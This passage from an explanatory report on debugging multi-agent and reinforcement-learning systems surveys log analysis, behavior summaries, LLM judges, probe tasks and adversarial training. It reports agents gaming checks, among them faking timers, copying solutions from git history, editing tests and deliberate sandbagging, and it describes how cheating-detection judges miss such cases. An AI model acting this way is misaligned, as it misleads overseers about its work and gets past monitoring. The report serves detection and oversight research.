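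Counting how often each agent is named as the cause of failure across many logs may be more useful than relying on the result for a single log. On the long logs, all three GPT-4o methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual logs. This is encouraging for finding training bugs, which tend to recur across episodes. But a model biased toward naming the busiest agent would also produce consistent counts, so people should check a sample by hand.

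### Reading long logs

Developers find this reading slow. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who described saving everything their agents wrote to one text file and reading it afterward. The researchers then built AGDebugger, which shows the messages in order and lets a developer go back to any message, edit it and continue from there.

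In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs of five agents, one with 71 messages and the other with 90. They had 15 minutes for each run. Those who could edit messages read for about ten minutes before trying a change. Either log would take at least 25 minutes to read in full at 250 words per minute, so they must have skimmed. In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the right answer. Two succeeded, both after editing an early message. People who edited later messages often couldn't tell whether the change had any effect.

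Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 practitioners, who wanted tools to show which agent was responsible for a result. One described a loop of three agents and asked, "Which agent should get what credit for this particular task?" This is the credit problem from joint training, and it evidently also arises for people whose agents never trained together. XAgen turns the log into a flowchart and adds a language model's assessment of each task. Eight people rated it above raw logs and a commercial dashboard, and one participant called the model's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". However, the study did not measure whether they found faults faster or more accurately. Ratings like these are weak evidence that a tool works, because explanations easily raised reviewers' confidence in earlier experiments.

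### Rewind, change one thing and rerun

A developer who suspects a particular step can test it by restoring the run to just before that step, changing one agent's message or action, and letting the run continue. If the failure disappears, the step may have caused it, but the failure may also have disappeared by chance.

Luan and colleagues measured how much outcomes vary by chance. They restarted failed tasks from the beginning without changing anything, using the model's least random setting, and the same failure returned only 68% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. One rerun gave the accepted answer to a question about snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago even though the fault remained, since the agents still had not found the weather records and were relying on general historical patterns.

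Their tool, SymTrace, reduces the role of luck by feeding the agents their recorded messages and tool results up to the chosen point and letting them run live only after it. The original failure then returned 81% of the time. The researchers also used the tool to change one step in each failure. When they picked a step with visible symptoms and gave the agent advice about them, they repaired 20% of failures. Without advice, changing a random step repaired 4%, and changing the last step repaired 1%. They tested the choice of step and the advice together, so it isn't clear which helped more.

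A careful test therefore includes reruns without the change. Suppose unchanged reruns succeed 10% of the time. A developer who edits a message and tries three times has a 27% chance of at least one success even if the edit does nothing. Five successes in ten tries would be much stronger evidence that the edit helped, since five or more would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, an example Epperson and colleagues give. Developers should therefore run these tests where agents can't reach real customers or systems.

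Testing agents one at a time also misses faults that only appear when two agents interact, like the two broken-down robots, and a large team has too many pairs to test them all. Developers can narrow the search by halves if only one agent is at fault, the failure is repeatable, and they have an older policy they trust. They put the older policy in half the agents, check whether the failure persists to learn which half contains the faulty agent, and then split that half the same way. Seven rounds are enough for 100 agents. Halving can go wrong when several agents share the fault, and it doesn't help when all of them run the same faulty policy.

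### From deployed teams to training runs

Nearly all of this evidence about logs comes from ready-made language models working together, not agents that learned together. A clearer instruction or a better tool often fixes a fault in those teams. After joint training, finding the decisive step isn't enough to fix the behavior. If a developer rewinds the warehouse simulation and stops robot B from picking up a delivered parcel, the loop ends for that episode, but B will do it again in the next one because doing so still increases its reward.

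The need for full records and unchanged reruns carries over, but the accuracy figures do not. Developers of trained agents have some advantages, since a simulator can often replay an episode exactly and the reward record shows what each agent earned at each step. They can use these in order:

1. Replay the episode unchanged to see how reliably the failure returns.
2. Change one agent's action at the suspected step and let the other policies respond.
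3. Compare what each reward component paid before and after the change.
4. Correct the suspected cause, whether it is the reward, an input or the training opponents, and train again from a saved version. Train another copy without the correction for comparison.

The last step takes the most compute because training runs differ by chance. If an exploit appears in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that five corrected runs would all be free of it even if the correction did nothing. Developers would need nine clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

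## Using automatic summaries of behavior

In a large project, nobody can watch or read more than a fraction of what the agents do, so developers often give reviewers a behavior summary, which is a selection of scenes, a chart or a text that stands in for the full record. Some summaries describe a learned policy, usually in a game or simulator. Others come from tools that search thousands of language-model logs. Both kinds can save a lot of time, but a reviewer can't find a fault that the summary leaves out. Several studies also found that people liked summaries that didn't help them judge an agent any better.

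### Picking the scenes where most is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, makes a short video from recordings of an agent. It treats a moment as important if the agent's choice makes a big difference to its future reward. To measure this, it uses the values that many learning algorithms estimate for each action:

importance of a situation = value of the best action − value of the worst action

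The program calculates this gap for every recorded situation, picks the largest ones and shows each with a few steps before and after. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also skips scenes that closely resemble ones it has already picked. A warehouse robot might have these values:

| Situation of robot B | Best action | Worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery almost empty, charger nearby | 35 | 5 | 30 |
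| Another robot approaching at a junction | 41 | 14 | 27 |
| Next to a parcel that robot A has just delivered | 43 | 40 | 3 |
| Driving down an empty aisle | 40 | 38 | 2 |

A two-scene video would show the battery and the junction. It would leave out the moment when B picks up the parcel A has just delivered, which is half of the parcel loop. B could earn almost as much by fetching a new parcel, so its values for that moment are close together.

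The values also come from the reward that may contain the bug. If the reward formula adds a point for a delivery to any station, the robot loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong station, so the gap is small in the scenes a supervisor would most want to see.

The method is better suited to faults with a large, immediate effect on reward. OpenAI's level-25 penalty would probably have produced a large gap just before a hero reached that level. But this would require a recorded game that lasted long enough and a network that had learned to predict the penalty.

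If the program picks scenes separately for each agent in a team, the scenes for A and B may come from different shifts, so a reviewer can't see that both robots handled the same parcel. With 20 scenes per robot, a team of 100 would also produce 2,000 clips. Adding up the gaps of all the agents in a scene would help with near-collisions, but it would still miss the parcel loop, because the gap is small for both robots.

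### Showing which agents worked together

Summarizing each agent separately can even suggest joint behavior that never happened. Suppose robots A and B choose among three aisles and never work in the same one during a shift. Each works in aisle 1 on 40% of shifts and in each of the other aisles on 30%. A summary of each robot's most common choice would put both in aisle 1.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed a summary that keeps track of joint work. It is meant for decentralized teams, in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The method has four steps:

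1. Record an episode and list the tasks each agent completed, in order.
2. Make one box for each task, labeled with every agent that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from each agent's task to its next task.
4. Remove any arrow that the remaining arrows already imply.

The result is a Hasse diagram, a chart of which tasks came before which. For example, robot A clears an aisle, helps lift a heavy crate and then charges its battery. Robot B scans a shelf, helps lift the same crate and then delivers it. Arrows run from "clear aisle" and "scan shelf" to "lift crate (A and B)", and from there to "charge" and "deliver". No path connects clearing the aisle with scanning the shelf, so the agents' own records don't show which happened first.

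In a study, 20 people each answered six questions using the new summaries and six using side-by-side graphs of each agent's behavior. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the summaries and 3.1 with the graphs. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another, but none required finding a fault. Participants saw the summary diagrams converted into a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules, so the study is better evidence that the diagrams' information is useful than that their visual form is. They rated the new summaries as slightly more complete but not clearly better in any other way.

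The diagrams are also less compact than they first appear, because each covers only one episode. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams of 8 boxes each, about 800 boxes in total. The side-by-side graphs covered the same episodes with 534 boxes. A reviewer who looks at only three of the diagrams may miss a fault in the others.

An idle robot should be easy to find in these diagrams, because its name won't be in any box. But the parcel loop could look like teamwork. When an agent completes a task that already has a box, the algorithm adds the agent to that box. If both deliveries appear in the log as "deliver parcel 12", the diagram will show A and B delivering it together. Developers can avoid this by giving every delivery its own number.

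Boggess and colleagues also generate answers to questions such as when two robots perform a certain task. Each answer separates the conditions that must hold from those that may. In a second study, 21 people predicted behavior more accurately with these answers than with answers merged from separate agents. But in the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, an answer listed 153 conditions that may hold and none that must. Such an answer would be of little use to a reviewer.

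### Written summaries

A written summary can describe a habit that runs through many episodes, which is hard to do with a few clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a program to turn what an agent saw and did in 50 episodes into sentences, then had GPT-4 Turbo summarize them. They tested this on seven agents, each working alone in a simple grid world on tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door.

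Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of six of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the generated texts covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the points in the generated texts. These figures measure agreement about ordinary behavior, not the share of faults a text would reveal. The students could also have missed the same things as the generated texts, because the videos were so short.

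The researchers then compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 people. About three-quarters preferred the text. But when people had to identify which of three agents a summary described, those with texts did no better than those with videos. For one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behavior, and one thought it revealed "code that the agent is using". GPT-4 Turbo generated the text from descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, without access to any code, so the reasons in the text were guesses.

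The program that writes the sentences also limits what a summary can contain. If it records only that "the robot delivered a parcel", the language model's summary can't show that the parcel went to the wrong station. Before using a summary, a reviewer should read a few of the program's sentences and check that they include the details the designers care about.

### Invented details and generous readers

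Language models also tend to assume that an agent is doing something sensible. Zhang, Guo and colleagues studied this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), using a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents helped as soon as they could, some explored every room first, and some followed a fixed route and ignored the rubble and victims.

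GPT-4 usually assumed that the agents were trying to rescue people. The researchers tested it on 20 ambiguous moments in which the agent was actually exploring first. Given only examples of what the agent saw and did, GPT-4 didn't identify the strategy in any of them. The researchers then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the policy, and gave GPT-4 the questions and answers that led to the action. With these, it identified the strategy in 90% of such cases. For agents on a fixed route, it was almost always wrong without the decision tree and right 80% of the time with it.

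GPT-4 described agents that ignored their tasks as if they were doing them. This is a serious weakness for finding bugs, because ignoring the task is the kind of fault a reviewer wants to find.

People did not reliably catch such errors. The researchers asked 29 participants to mark false or illogical statements in explanations, and found no significant link between whether people marked an explanation and whether it contained invented details. The estimate is so imprecise that invented details could have made the odds of marking an explanation anywhere from about four times lower to ten times higher. The study doesn't prove that people can't spot invented details, but it gives a team no reason to rely on people to do so.

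In follow-up interviews, some participants said they knew an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy. They still rated it as at least as helpful as a better one, because it could have been true of a different agent. A review form can guard against this by including a field for the episode and time step that support each statement, and an instruction to reject any statement reviewers can't find in the record.

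### Showing what an update changed

Reviewers often have to judge a new version of an agent, for example after a developer has corrected the reward. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to show people how the new version differs from the old one. In the study, 280 people corrected the moves of an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the software offered an updated policy based on the corrections. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

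One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers called a salient contrast. A third group saw them on a random board, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who had seen the familiar board chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who had seen the contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The familiar board was more useful for judging performance on that board alone. When an update had improved performance there, people who had seen the familiar board were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the contrast group. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking them which display they liked would not have revealed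 the difference in accuracy.

A warehouse team could run the old and new policies from the same 50 starting layouts and show reviewers the layout where the results differ most. In the experiment, the researchers had a correct score for choosing which difference to show. If the warehouse team uses a reward that contains a bug, a policy that exploits the bug may score higher and look better in the comparison when it is actually worse. It is safer to compare the policies on something the designers care about that the reward may have left out, such as the number of parcels that reach the station that ordered them.

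The largest difference may also be unusual, so reviewers should see the average result across all 50 layouts next to it. And the method can't reveal a fault that both versions share equally. If the old and new robots both use the parcel loop, the comparison will show both doing so, with no difference between them.

### Asking questions of thousands of logs

A single log from a language-model agent can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Docent, which the research lab Transluce released in March 2025, uses language models to search and group such logs. In an early demonstration, it showed that agents were trying to use software packages missing from InterCode, a test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A fault in the environment had therefore caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of skill.

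Transluce's *Search and clustering* explains that a Docent search is a rubric, a written description of what to look for, which a language model applies to each run. To measure how common a behavior is, a team can turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a judge, a language model that labels runs. Experts can label some runs themselves, and Transluce suggests using those labels to improve the judge.

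Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presented a way to combine counting with reading. In a plan, a query step filters or counts recorded data, and a reading step asks a language model about the results. For example, Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes checking each log for attempts to open files that don't exist, then grouping those attempts by cause. A coding agent can write these plans, which Transluce now recommends over its older search.

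If a warehouse team's robots exchange messages, the team could run a query to list every parcel that earned more than one point, then use a reading step to summarize what the robots wrote about those parcels. The query alone would reveal the parcel loop, and it would give the same answer every time. Teams should therefore use queries for anything they can count and reading steps only for questions about meaning.

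Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes reports that cite the runs behind each claim. A reviewer can open those runs and check whether the claim is true. The citations don't help the reviewer find a fault that the report leaves out, so the reviewer also needs to read some uncited runs.

Rubrics need testing too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers had Claude Fable expand a short description of each behavior into a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which they edited by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen runs, checked cases flagged as severe and compared the results with a small set of runs labeled by hand. After several revisions, they had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge flagged cases. This reduces false alarms but can't reveal cases that a rubric missed, so the team also needs the hand-labeled runs.

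### How much cheating a judge catches

METR, an organization that tests AI models, built a dataset called MALT to measure how accurate such judges are. It contains 10,919 records of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the records, and METR tested judges only on those. In 103 runs, agents cheated without anyone asking them to. The dataset also includes many runs in which METR told an agent to sabotage its work or to sandbag (deliberately underperform).

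The best judges had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of honest runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best judges caught 87% of reward-hacking runs and 78% of sandbagging runs.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating. A judge with those rates would catch 87 of them and also flag 495 honest runs. At ten minutes per run, checking every flagged run would take 97 hours, which is more than two weeks of full-time work for one person. Checking all 10,000 runs would take almost 1,700 hours.

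Real cheating may be harder to detect than the cheating in these tests. METR found the unprompted examples partly by looking for unusual scores and words such as "exploit", so the dataset probably contains few subtle cheats. The sandbagging runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet following instructions, and another model then removed mentions of those instructions from its reasoning. METR warns that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a log. However, the best judge tested was GPT-5, and newer models may do better.

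The judges also missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that was asked to make a program faster instead changed the clock so that measured times shrank by a factor of 1,000. It described this in a code comment as a "performance trick". The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0. Its explanation would have misled a reviewer who read nothing else, because it said the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers" (faking the clock).

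### Finding out what to ask

A rubric is useful only when someone can describe the fault. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, give an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known software problems. One agent ran "git log", which lists past changes to a project, to find and copy the official solution. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after they described the exploit. This is a single case, and programmers often run "git log" for good reasons, but a human reviewer could easily accept the same explanation.

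The tool Hodoscope searches for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests.

1. The software splits each log into single actions.
2. A language model describes each action in general terms, such as "read lines from a source file", and leaves out project and file names.
3. The software places the descriptions on a map, with similar ones close together.
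4. At each point on the map, it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under review.
5. A reviewer opens actions from the areas where the difference is largest and decides whether they are a problem.

The researchers used Hodoscope on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the designers have removed from a software project. One cluster stood out for the model MiniMax-M2.5, which was copying the original code from the project history that the designers had left in place. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The scores are consistent with a test of 16 tasks, in which 12.5 points is two tasks, so chance could explain some of those smaller drops.

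To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would open before reaching a confirmed exploit.

| Exploit | Share of the group's actions | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from history in Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Editing tests in ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
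| Reading history in SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

With Hodoscope, reviewers had to check 6 to 23 times fewer actions to find an exploit. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the exploit was rarest. In the other two tests, most of the reduction came from the summaries and the map. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes the exploit on first seeing it, which people often fail to do. Running the tool on 11,855 actions costs only about $35.

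Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison between groups. If every group uses an exploit equally often, the exploit won't stand out, and one that appears in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster. When all the agents in a team share one policy, developers could compare versions saved early and late in training. An exploit learned in between should then appear as a difference, but so will every useful skill learned in that time.

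None of the three tests involved faults between agents, and the method would probably miss many such faults. If warehouse robots kept passing the same parcel around in a loop, the descriptions would include only normal actions, such as "picked up a parcel" and "delivered a parcel". The parcel number would reveal the loop, but the descriptions leave out that kind of detail.

Once a reviewer has found an exploit, the team can add it to a judge's instructions, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of four judges. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge. But GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest, caught only 58% of cheating runs at a 5% false alarm rate, down from 86%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the judge focus too narrowly on those patterns. A team should therefore retest a judge whenever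 it changes the instructions.

### Following a whole training run

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to summarize how a language model's behavior changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and compete for territory. They compared two kinds of summary, using 6,400 game records from one successful and one unsuccessful training run.

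One approach used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the numbers inside a language model into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers applied it to a separate model, Gemma 3, as it read the game records, rather than to the model they were training. They looked for features that became more or less common as training went on, then had a language model describe these features and group similar ones.

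For the other kind, language models summarized each game and then each batch of 36 games, and Claude Opus 4.5 suggested what had changed over time. A game record contains about 50,000 tokens, so a 10,000-token batch summary is about 1/180 as long as the records it covers.

The features detected details of language, such as a growing tendency to write like Napoleon, while the summaries detected broader changes, such as more alliances against Germany.

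The features also led the researchers to a reward bug. The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, and 1 point for gaining a supply center, the territory that matters most. Fifty messages were therefore worth as much as one supply center, and the model learned to send duplicates. While reading these cases, the researchers noticed that it had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both patterns. Someone who looked only for behavior that earned points would have missed the diary entries.

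A feature linked to correctly ending a phase of the game began to separate the unsuccessful run from the successful one at batch 6, while their rewards stayed similar until batch 9. The researchers already knew which run had failed when they found this, and they had only one run of each kind. Counting how often the model used the command that ends a phase might have been a simpler way to reveal the same problem.

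People had mixed success using the output. Three developers of the training environment rated 54 proposed changes. They found 90% of those from written summaries helpful, compared with 85% from grouped features and 63% from single features. In a second study, 32 people guessed which of two short excerpts came from later in training, first without a proposed change to guide them and then with one. Accuracy improved for 7 of the 12 changes from grouped features, but for only 1 of the 6 from written summaries.

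The test put the written summaries at a disadvantage, because they described patterns across a whole game and the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. There were also only about 15 responses for each proposed change, including those given without guidance. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about relying on expert ratings. Two of the changes from grouped features that sounded most like bug reports, "corrupted text output" and "tool/environment errors", lowered accuracy by 19 and 23 percentage points.

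### Matching the summary to the fault

The table below suggests where each tool is most useful. These suggestions are based on how the tools work as well as on the studies, because none of the studies measured how many training bugs reviewers found with each kind of summary.

| Tool | Faults it suits | Faults it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | A sudden large gain or loss of reward | Faults that the agent's own values treat as unimportant |
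| Task diagrams | Idle agents and tasks done in the wrong order | Faults in how agents carry out a task |
| Written summaries | Habits that recur across many episodes | Pointless behavior that sounds sensible when described |
| Contrast demonstrations | Harm caused by an update | Faults that both versions share |
| Docent queries | Anything the team can count, such as repeated deliveries | Events that the log doesn't record |
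| Docent rubrics and judges | Known faults in text that is too long to read | Faults nobody has described, and cheats with a good excuse |
| Hodoscope | New exploits that are common in one group of runs | Very rare exploits, and faults spread across several normal actions |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Gradual changes in wording or tool use during training | Strategies that show only over a whole game |

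A team can test automatic summaries before relying on them by planting a fault in some episodes, then measuring how often the fault is visible in the summary and how often reviewers recognize it when it is. If the fault is visible in 40% of the summaries and reviewers recognize it in 60% of those, they will catch it in 24% of the episodes that contain it. Training the reviewers more could raise that to 40% at most. To do better, the team would have to change what the summaries include or send reviewers back to the full record.

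## Adding tests that do not depend on anyone noticing

A behavior summary can show reviewers a fault, but they still have to recognize it. Some tests reveal faults through their results instead. For example, developers can give agents a task with a known best score or train an opponent to beat them. These tests also have blind spots because somebody has to choose what to test, so a team still needs to measure how much its reviewers miss.

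### Tiny tasks with a known answer

A probe environment is a task so small that developers know exactly what a working agent should learn. It tests whether the learning code works at all, whereas the hide-and-seek transfer tests measured whether skills carried over to new tasks. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the AgileRL software library's documentation, describes a series of increasingly hard probes. Several test the value network, which predicts future reward.

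| Probe | What the agent should learn | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | The only situation it sees is worth 1 | How the value network learns |
| Observation-dependent reward | The reward depends on what it sees | How the value network uses its inputs |
| Discounted reward | A later reward counts for less | The discounting of future reward |
| Fixed-observation policy | One action earns more than another | How the policy updates |
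| Observation-dependent policy | The best action depends on what it sees | The algorithm as a whole, or its settings |
| Multi-agent policy | The best action when reward depends on what every agent does | The multi-agent part of the algorithm |

The probes are cheap. AgileRL's multi-agent example uses 1,000 learning steps for the simplest and 8,000 for the hardest.

A warehouse team could build a similar probe for two robots. A light shows red or green at random. Robot A should go to station 1 on red and station 2 on green, and robot B should always go to the other station. Each robot earns 1 point if both choose correctly and nothing otherwise, and then the episode ends.

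| Average reward per robot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both robots have learned the right answer |
| 0.5 | One or both robots can't see the light, or one robot's policy isn't updating |
| 0.25 | Both robots are choosing at random |

If the average is 0.5, the developers can test each robot alone with a light that is always red. A robot that can't see the light will still learn which station earns a point, but a robot whose policy isn't updating won't. Neither test requires anyone to judge whether the robots' behavior looks right.

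These probes check the learning code, so agents can pass all of them and still train on a faulty reward. To test the reward as well, the team can put its real reward function and scanner into a tiny warehouse with two robots, one station and one parcel. The highest legitimate score is 1, so if the trained robots score more, the formula or the simulator has a loophole. This probe would expose the parcel loop, but it needs two robots to do so because the scanner already ignores repeat deliveries by the same robot. Catching a loop that involves three robots would take a probe with at least that many.

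Probes can have loopholes too. In AgileRL's second and third probes for language models, the right answer is always 1, 2 or 3, and the model earns full reward if the right digit appears anywhere in its text. A model that always writes "123" would earn full reward without using the prompt. According to AgileRL, some of its scripts also measure exact matches, which would reveal this behavior.

### Automatic diagnosis during training

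Some tools look for signs of trouble during the real training run. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) describes a tool that records rewards, actions and the network's internal numbers, compares them with patterns that healthy training usually follows, and displays a warning with possible causes when they don't match. For example, an agent normally tries many different actions early in training and fewer later, so a sharp early drop in variety may mean that it has stopped exploring too soon.

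The researchers tested RLExplorer on 12 real faults in 11 programs from Stack Overflow. It correctly diagnosed 10 of them and slowed training by about 16% on average. One of the two it missed was an error in calculating discounted reward, which RLExplorer doesn't check because developers can calculate it in several valid ways. It did warn that the agent's reward was far below the maximum.

In a second test, 15 people who develop reinforcement-learning systems looked for five planted faults in a short program. They worked by hand for 15 minutes and then with RLExplorer for 10 minutes. By hand they diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults, and six people diagnosed none, even though the researchers had marked where the faults were. With the tool they diagnosed an average of 3.13 more.

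This comparison probably overstates the tool's advantage. Everyone used it second, after 15 minutes with the program, and no group kept working by hand for the extra time. All five faults were also kinds that RLExplorer checks for. The manual result is still a useful warning for teams that expect engineers to find such faults by reading code.

None of the five was a reward bug, and all the programs in both tests trained a single agent. Some of the tool's assumptions may fail in joint training. One is that rewards become steadier over time, but in hide-and-seek they shifted whenever one team discovered a new strategy, so developers training several agents should expect more false alarms. The tool could also miss the parcel loop, since two robots that have perfected it would earn a high, steady reward.

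### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Developers can train another agent to look for weaknesses they haven't imagined and so can't write a probe or a warning for. DeepMind did this on a large scale for AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the method to practicing with a friend who tries to expose your flaws rather than to beat everyone.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of 12 agents in training, along with saved copies of their earlier versions. Three main agents trained to beat the whole league. Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter's strategy could be useless against other opponents as long as it beat its target.

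The main agents then practiced against the strategies that beat them. For about half of their games, the software chose past opponents using this weight:

weight of an opponent = (1 − chance of beating it)^p

With p = 2, an opponent that the main agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent therefore plays the first opponent 25 times as often as the second. If the software chose all opponents equally often, the agent might seldom face a rare but effective strategy among the league's almost 900 players.

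In a smaller experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. However, exploiters require a lot of compute. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 specialized chips for 44 days, so the nine exploiters used three-quarters of the chips. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later attempt to reproduce the method, reports that one training period for the exploiters would have taken more than 10 days, and that shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to keep up with the main agent.

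AlphaStar's main exploiters also became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit, and the agents did get better against separate test opponents. But Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt the system in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* and concluded that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. They also pointed out that strong human players easily beat the published AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack using gun towers built near the opponent's base. The professional player MaNa told DeepMind that he, too, could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

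An exploiter that finds nothing may therefore have missed a fault, just as a reviewer who reports nothing may have. Huang and colleagues tried to improve the search by assigning some exploiters particular strategies, including ones the main agent had rarely carried out. A team can also test an exploiter by planting a known weakness in a copy of its agents and checking whether the exploiter finds it.

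### How a weak player beat the strongest Go program

The clearest case of a test finding what observers had missed comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and is far better than any human. The adversary could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

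Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game early, when the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which is more than enough for superhuman play. Visits are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 10 million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although the adversary beat KataGo, it played so badly in general that it lost to human amateurs.

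Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and studying its analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Strong players had not found it by watching normal games because large rings of stones are very rare in them. People understood the weakness easily once they saw how the adversary produced these rings. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

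Watching another thousand normal games would have done little good. Someone, or some program, had to steer the game toward the weakness.

### What happened after the fixes

KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two more defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

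| Go program | Visits per move | Win rate of the best-suited new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the fix | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a trend, because more visits usually make a program harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, for example, although another beat the same program in 42% of games at 65,536. The defenses made attacks harder, but none stopped a newly trained adversary. Most successful adversaries still used some kind of ring. The exception was the 91% adversary, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

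In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network and reduced their measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games from the original study, so the result doesn't show how the new network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. After a repair, other teams should train a new adversary as well as repeat the old test, because the old test can show only that the old attack no longer works.

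All of these adversaries played against their targets, while a warehouse team needs to find faults among agents that work together. One untested possibility is to train a copy of the robots to maximize the gap between the reward formula and an independent count of useful work:

loophole score = points from the formula − parcels delivered to the right station for the first time

Two robots that deliver one parcel 20 times would have a loophole score of 19, so training would push them toward the parcel loop. The score works only if the independent count is correct. Searching for situations that expose failures may also take less compute than training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which trains no new agent and instead searches for settings in which a multi-agent policy fails.

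### Planting faults to measure the review

A team can measure its reviewers' recall with seeded faults:

1. Change something on purpose, such as making the reward formula ignore which station receives a parcel.
2. Train a separate copy of the agents until the faulty behavior appears.
3. Mix recordings of that copy into the ordinary review without telling the reviewers which they are.
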